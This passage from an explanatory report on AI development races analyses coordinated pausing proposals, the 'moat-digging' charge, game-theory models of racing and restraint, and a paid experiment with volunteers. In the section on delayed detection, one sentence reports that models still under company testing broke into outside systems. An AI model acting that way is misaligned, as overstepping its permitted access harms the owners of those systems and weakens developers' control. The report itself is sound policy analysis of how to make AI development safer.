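Limits based on loss raise a different problem, which is that developers do not all measure loss on the same texts. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which its rivals do not have, so nobody can compare Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's point by point. Developers would need a common set of texts that stayed secret, because a company could lower its loss by training on the texts or on something very similar. An outside evaluator could keep the texts and test every company's models, and the companies would then also not have to show one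 another their results.

None of this extends to China, where American evaluators are unlikely to be allowed to work inside AI companies in the near future. Governments could instead monitor the supply of advanced chips and the power use of large data centres, which are hard to hide. That would show roughly how much computing power a country had, but not how the country was using it. Recent progress has come partly from using computing power more efficiently, so a country could keep to a limit on chips and still improve its models.

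### The "moat-digging" charge

The administration's complaint has some basis. If every company slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead. Compulsory tests and evaluators cost a large company a small share of its budget but could seriously burden a challenger. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China, which would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors.

But whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. Suppose the best developer has a loss of 1.00 and a rival has 1.05, and both agree to stop at 0.95 until they have better safeguards. The leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the rival catches up. Anthropic's 14-day wait works similarly because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A leader trying to protect its position would prefer a rule that slowed everyone by the same percentage, or one that made entering the market expensive.

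The testing and auditing requirements are therefore the part of Amodei's plan most open to the charge. He has limited them to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small start-ups but not a company about to challenge the leaders. Congress could reduce the burden by having the government pay for the tests.

The critics have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a slowdown or tighter export controls could cost it sales. The charge also fits the employees poorly, because some of the July signatories work for Meta and Thinking Machines. Those companies were trying to catch up, so they would gain nothing from keeping Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

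### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, had already outlined how such a scheme might work. The process begins with tests for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and the other developers are told, so that they can pause related work too. Researchers then study the danger and put precautions in place, and the companies resume only when they have met agreed safety conditions. The paper describes four versions, which differ mainly in what makes the companies stop.

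| What makes developers pause | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public pressure, with every pause voluntary | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic's delays |
| An agreement among the developers | OpenAI's proposed common limits |
| An agreement to pause if one shared auditor finds that any developer's model has failed | METR's presence inside both Anthropic and OpenAI |
| A legal duty to test models and to pause if they are dangerous | Amodei's proposed federal law |

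In practice, the companies' attempt to slow down together is still voluntary, though they do face public pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A movement called Team Human has begun to campaign for an international agreement to slow down, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

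The effort is incomplete even by the standards of the voluntary version. OpenAI came closest to GovAI's scheme when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests, but no other developer is known to have paused related work in response. Anthropic's six-week delay had a different trigger, since Amodei said explicitly that no incident had caused it.

Alaga and Schuett thought the approach promising but warned that developers would have to find a way around antitrust law. A shared auditor might help, because the companies would deal with it instead of with one another, but a court could still treat their matching contracts as a single agreement. METR already works inside the two leading developers, so part of this arrangement exists. METR would also need permission to warn one company about a danger it had found at the other, and both companies would have to promise in advance to stop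 when it gave such a warning.

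## Models and an experiment on racing and restraint

By December 2026 the leading developers had endorsed a joint slowdown without agreeing on a limit. Game theorists have built simplified models of races between developers to work out when competitors would hold back out of self-interest. Two researchers have also run an experiment in which volunteers raced each other for money. In the models, two companies can get stuck in a race that leaves both worse off, and restraint is harder to sustain the longer each company takes to see what the other is doing. The experiment provides weaker evidence, since its results supported neither of its main hypotheses.

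### A race for a single prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing to complete a fixed number of development steps. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. Safe work completes one step per round and costs a little extra. Unsafe work completes *s* steps per round (*s* > 1), but a team that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A team that works unsafely half the time runs half the risk.

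As in the media model described earlier, the teams tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try another at random, rather than calculating the best one.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round, so the outcome depends on speed and risk. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the disaster risk is 60%, and the prize is worth 100 for each round of a safe race. The table shows a team's average earnings per round.

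| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 50 | 0 |
| Team works unsafely | 60 | 30 |

Two safe teams split the prize of 100, so each gets 50. Two unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of the time, which raises the prize to 150 per round, or 75 each, but each team has only a 40% chance of keeping its share, so it earns 30 on average. An unsafe team always beats a safe one and has a 40% chance of keeping the whole 150, so it earns 60 on average and the safe team gets nothing. Each team therefore earns more on average by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both worked safely than if both worked unsafely.

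In general, when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, the teams are better off if they all work safely. But safe work spreads only if it earns more on average than unsafe work when half of the other teams are safe and half are unsafe. For that, 3*s*(1 − *p*) must be less than 1, so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, safe work is better for the teams when *p* is above 33%, but it spreads only when *p* is above 78%.

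| Disaster risk | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Han and colleagues call the middle range the dilemma zone and argue that regulators need to change behaviour only there.

The zone contains two problems. Below a risk of about 67%, a team gains by working unsafely even if it is certain that its rival will work safely. Between 67% and 78%, a team does better by working safely if its rival does too, but it earns nothing if the rival turns out to work unsafely. At a risk of 70%, for example, a team with a safe rival earns 50 by working safely and 45 by working unsafely. Reliable information about the rival could be enough to solve the second problem, but the first also requires a reward or a penalty.

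Teams that start safely and then copy their rival's last move do little to help in a short race. Such a team reacts one round late, when an unsafe rival is already half a step ahead and can keep that lead until it wins the prize.

When the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more, however, safe and copying teams do well, and the chance of being caught affects behaviour more than speed does. Adding teams enlarges the dilemma zone in both short and long races, partly because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team.

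These conclusions are based only on the teams' own earnings. Han and colleagues found the same boundaries for short races when a disaster also hurts the other racers, but their calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race. A 30% risk might be worth taking for a company that could lose only its investment, but it would be intolerable if the disaster killed people. The lowest row of risks is therefore a poor guide to when frontier developers should be left alone.

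### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe teams that can change their rivals' speed. A safe team can slow down a rival that worked unsafely in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, or it can speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

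Sanctions reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone, even when they slowed the punisher as much as its target. If a sanction was strong enough to stop both teams, safe work could prevail throughout the zone. But sanctions that slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little also led to what the researchers call over-regulation, suppressing unsafe work when the risk was low and fast development would have left the teams better off.

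Rewards avoided over-regulation but were usually less effective. In one example, a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's. The rewarding strategy can then start to spread against unsafe teams at a risk of 44% instead of 78%. However, safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better than teams that give them. Rewarding teams therefore stay rare, although they help safe teams displace unsafe ones. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

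The sanctions in this model start one round after the unsafe work, in a race of about 100 steps. Real fines come much later relative to the pace of AI development, and a sanction cannot slow a developer down if it arrives after the race is over. The year without fines under the EU's AI Act, for example, was longer than a developer's model usually stays in the lead.

A regulator that doesn't know the risk could let companies decide whether to make a binding promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added a stage before the race, when teams could pledge to work safely. The pledge was conditional, taking effect only if both teams made it. Teams faced a sanction for breaking a pledge but not for refusing to make one.

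Teams using the main pledging strategies work unsafely against a team that refuses to pledge. In the example with a 60% risk, two pledging teams earn 50 each. If one team refuses, both work unsafely and earn 30, so the refuser can no longer earn 60 by exploiting a careful rival. If pledging costs nothing and nobody cheats, pledging teams beat refusers whenever the risk is above 33%, instead of only above 78%. When the risk is lower, teams can refuse to pledge and work quickly without punishment. Han and colleagues found similar results whether the rival or an outside institution imposed the sanction, but some cheats survived if sanctions were inefficient.

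This result supports voluntary pledges more strongly than the pledges of 2023 and 2024 do, because those had no sanctions. California's SB 53 is closer to the model, since the state can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. But teams in the model cannot argue over what "safe" means, as OpenAI and The Midas Project did over OpenAI's framework. The model's pledges can also harm the public, because when one team refuses to pledge, the other stops being careful too.

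Someone also has to detect the companies that cheat. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to include private regulators that governments pay to inspect AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and the companies see its choice before deciding how carefully to work.

Paying regulators a bounty for each breach they catch is self-defeating. Good regulators deter breaches and so earn no bounties. They then have no reason to keep paying for good tests, and companies can go back to unsafe work. Bova and colleagues recommend instead paying a regulator every time unless it misses a breach it should have caught. A government would need enough expertise of its own to discover the miss, perhaps long afterwards. Very generous payments could also cause over-regulation.

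### Two firms and a moving safety line

A disaster in the basic race model mainly hurts the team that caused it, and the race has a finish. On 24 September 2026, 12 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, two economists published a model without either feature. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. Their model has four parts:

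1. **Capability.** Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total progress it has made.
2. **Safety.** A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
3. **Danger.** There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. A pause does not end the danger until the threshold catches up.
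4. **Profit.** A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Both firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by staying exactly on the safety line and advancing at speed *g*.

Suppose *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, with time in years. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 30% a year from its own progress and loses 20% to its rival's, for a net growth rate of 10%. If both pace, they move at half the speed and their profits grow at 5%. Starting on the safety line, pacing forever is worth 1 / (0.2 − 0.05), or about 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing forever is worth 1 / (0.2 − 0.1 + *h*), where *h* is a constant hazard above the line. The two are equal when *h* is 0.05, or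 about a 5% chance of disaster in a year, because the hazard then cancels the five percentage points of extra growth from racing.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose together. But each firm controls only its own speed, so the outcome they prefer may not last. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs for this condition: (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.05 in the example, and (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15.

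| Hazard above the line | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff coincides with the point where the payoffs are equal. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as in a joint race, and it earns at least as much because its rival is no further ahead than it would be if both raced. So if a joint race is worth more than pacing, either firm will race even if the other keeps pacing.

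The upper cutoff depends on whether a firm would ever slow down against a rival that always races. A firm that is ahead can keep the most advanced technology on the safety line until its rival catches up. The firm gives up half of its 30% growth by doing so, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.15.

Between the cutoffs, the firms can get stuck in a race. At a hazard of 0.10, both would be a third richer if they paced, but a firm that is level with its rival cannot remove the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival will cross the line anyway. An executive could therefore want everyone to slow down and still have a financial reason to race. If the firms do start pacing, each has a reason to continue, because it expects any breakaway to set off a permanent race.

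Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the safety line moved at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms could stay safe while giving up much less growth.

The discount rate has no effect on the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, because the extra growth and the danger both begin as soon as the firms cross the line. If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, a high discount rate favours racing, because the worst danger comes later and impatient firms give it less weight, as they would a distant fine.

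Waiting too long to slow down can also remove the incentive to do so. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, two level firms will pause only if the safety line can catch up with them within about 2.3 years. They reach that limit after racing for 2.3 years. If they race for longer, a pause would mean giving up growth while staying in danger for so long that both prefer to keep racing.

All these figures reflect the firms' interests, not the public's. In the example, five percentage points of extra growth exactly compens
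a firm for a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to society.

### When rivals see each other late

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each new AI model stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that has agreed to pace can use this time to race in secret. Its rival will race too once it finds out, but it can never close the gap because both firms then move at full speed. A longer delay gives the cheating firm a larger permanent lead.

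The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. Their formula gives these results for the same invented firms.

| Hazard above the line | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 0.7 years |
| 0.08 | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

When the danger is only slightly above the level at which the payoffs are equal, a firm gives up little by starting a race, so even a small secret lead is tempting. When the danger is very high, a firm does not want to race even if nobody is watching. The lengths in years come from invented growth rates and are not estimates for Anthropic or OpenAI.

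Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag, though this works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. Their version with a lag also assumes that a hidden model poses no danger until release, but in the summer of 2026, models that companies were still testing broke into outside systems. A firm that took this danger seriously would find secret racing somewhat less attractive.

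In July, the same economists had studied a related delay in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, a firm that stops developing the technology can never restart, and its rival learns about the stop only after a random delay. The danger comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further development, both stop by a definite point. If they learn too slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

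Faster detection can sometimes make matters worse. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When firms have little trust in each other, they always race. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt a firm that would otherwise have stopped first to wait for confirmation, because it loses less by waiting. Only much faster detection makes an early stop sustainable again. Developers that promise to slow down once their rivals do are in a similar position, so a little more transparency may encourage them to keep waiting.

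### Paid volunteers in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, funded part of Han's work on the experiment and on the race models of 2019 to 2021.

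In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

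The winner could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% risk. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap.

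After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with the 10% cap. Players in that group chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time, and the difference from the other two groups was barely statistically significant. The comparison is also less reliable than one from a single randomised trial, because the new group played later and included a much larger share of South Africans (69%, against 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group).

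The payoffs help explain why raising the cap, even ninefold, changed so little. The table shows the average points for a player in a nine-round race against someone who always chooses safe development.

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and it carries a risk of at most 10%. So under every cap, a player facing a careful rival has a strong reason to take a small lead. The higher caps mainly hurt players who are unsafe in most rounds.

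Among the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found, the clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. People who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After both players had chosen safely, the further behind a player was, the more likely they were to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. All these findings are exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect because each choice depends on everything that happened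 earlier in the race.

Players in this experiment faced a possible loss only at the end of the race, so the penalty was in a sense delayed. Raising the risk of loss from 60% to 90% had no measurable effect, as one would expect if people gave little weight to late losses. But the value of a small lead explains the result at least as well, and the researchers never changed when the loss occurred. They could test the effect of delay by comparing a possible loss after each unsafe choice with an equally likely loss at the end.

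### The assumptions that matter most

The September model's most important simplification is probably its assumption that safety research moves at a fixed speed. In reality, a slowdown could make safety research faster or slower. Anthropic moved staff to safety work while it delayed its next model, which should speed up that work. But if Amodei is right that researchers learn little from weak models, a pause that began too early might have slowed safety research as well.

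The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety line is, but real developers do not, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest. Two companies could both intend to stay on the line and still accuse each other of crossing it. A threat to race after any breach would then be dangerous, because a mistake could start a race.

With more than two companies, each has more rivals to watch. The basic race model suggests this makes safety harder. Fudenberg and Koh think their July result about immediate detection extends to larger groups, because each company that stops can expect the rest to notice and stop too. They worked out the effects of delayed detection only for two companies.

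In a follow-up to the experiment, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the game in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size. The pattern differed between AI models, and some could recite the rules but not keep track of the race or calculate payoffs, so the results are weak evidence about what companies would do.

The volunteers are also a poor substitute for executives. They played for a bonus of at most £5, finished within minutes, and had no shareholders, regulators or staff to answer to. People who copy an anonymous rival in such a game might behave differently with a company at stake, though it is hard to say in which direction.

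In both the experiment and the basic race model, the winner gets nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, points out that most existing models focus on such races, but real AI development need not work that way. Several AI companies already earn large revenues at the same time, so finishing second may be quite profitable. A small lead would then be worth less than it was to the volunteers, and a developer would have less to lose by taking the time to work safely. However, firms in the September model can still get trapped in a race, even though that model does not depend on a single prize.
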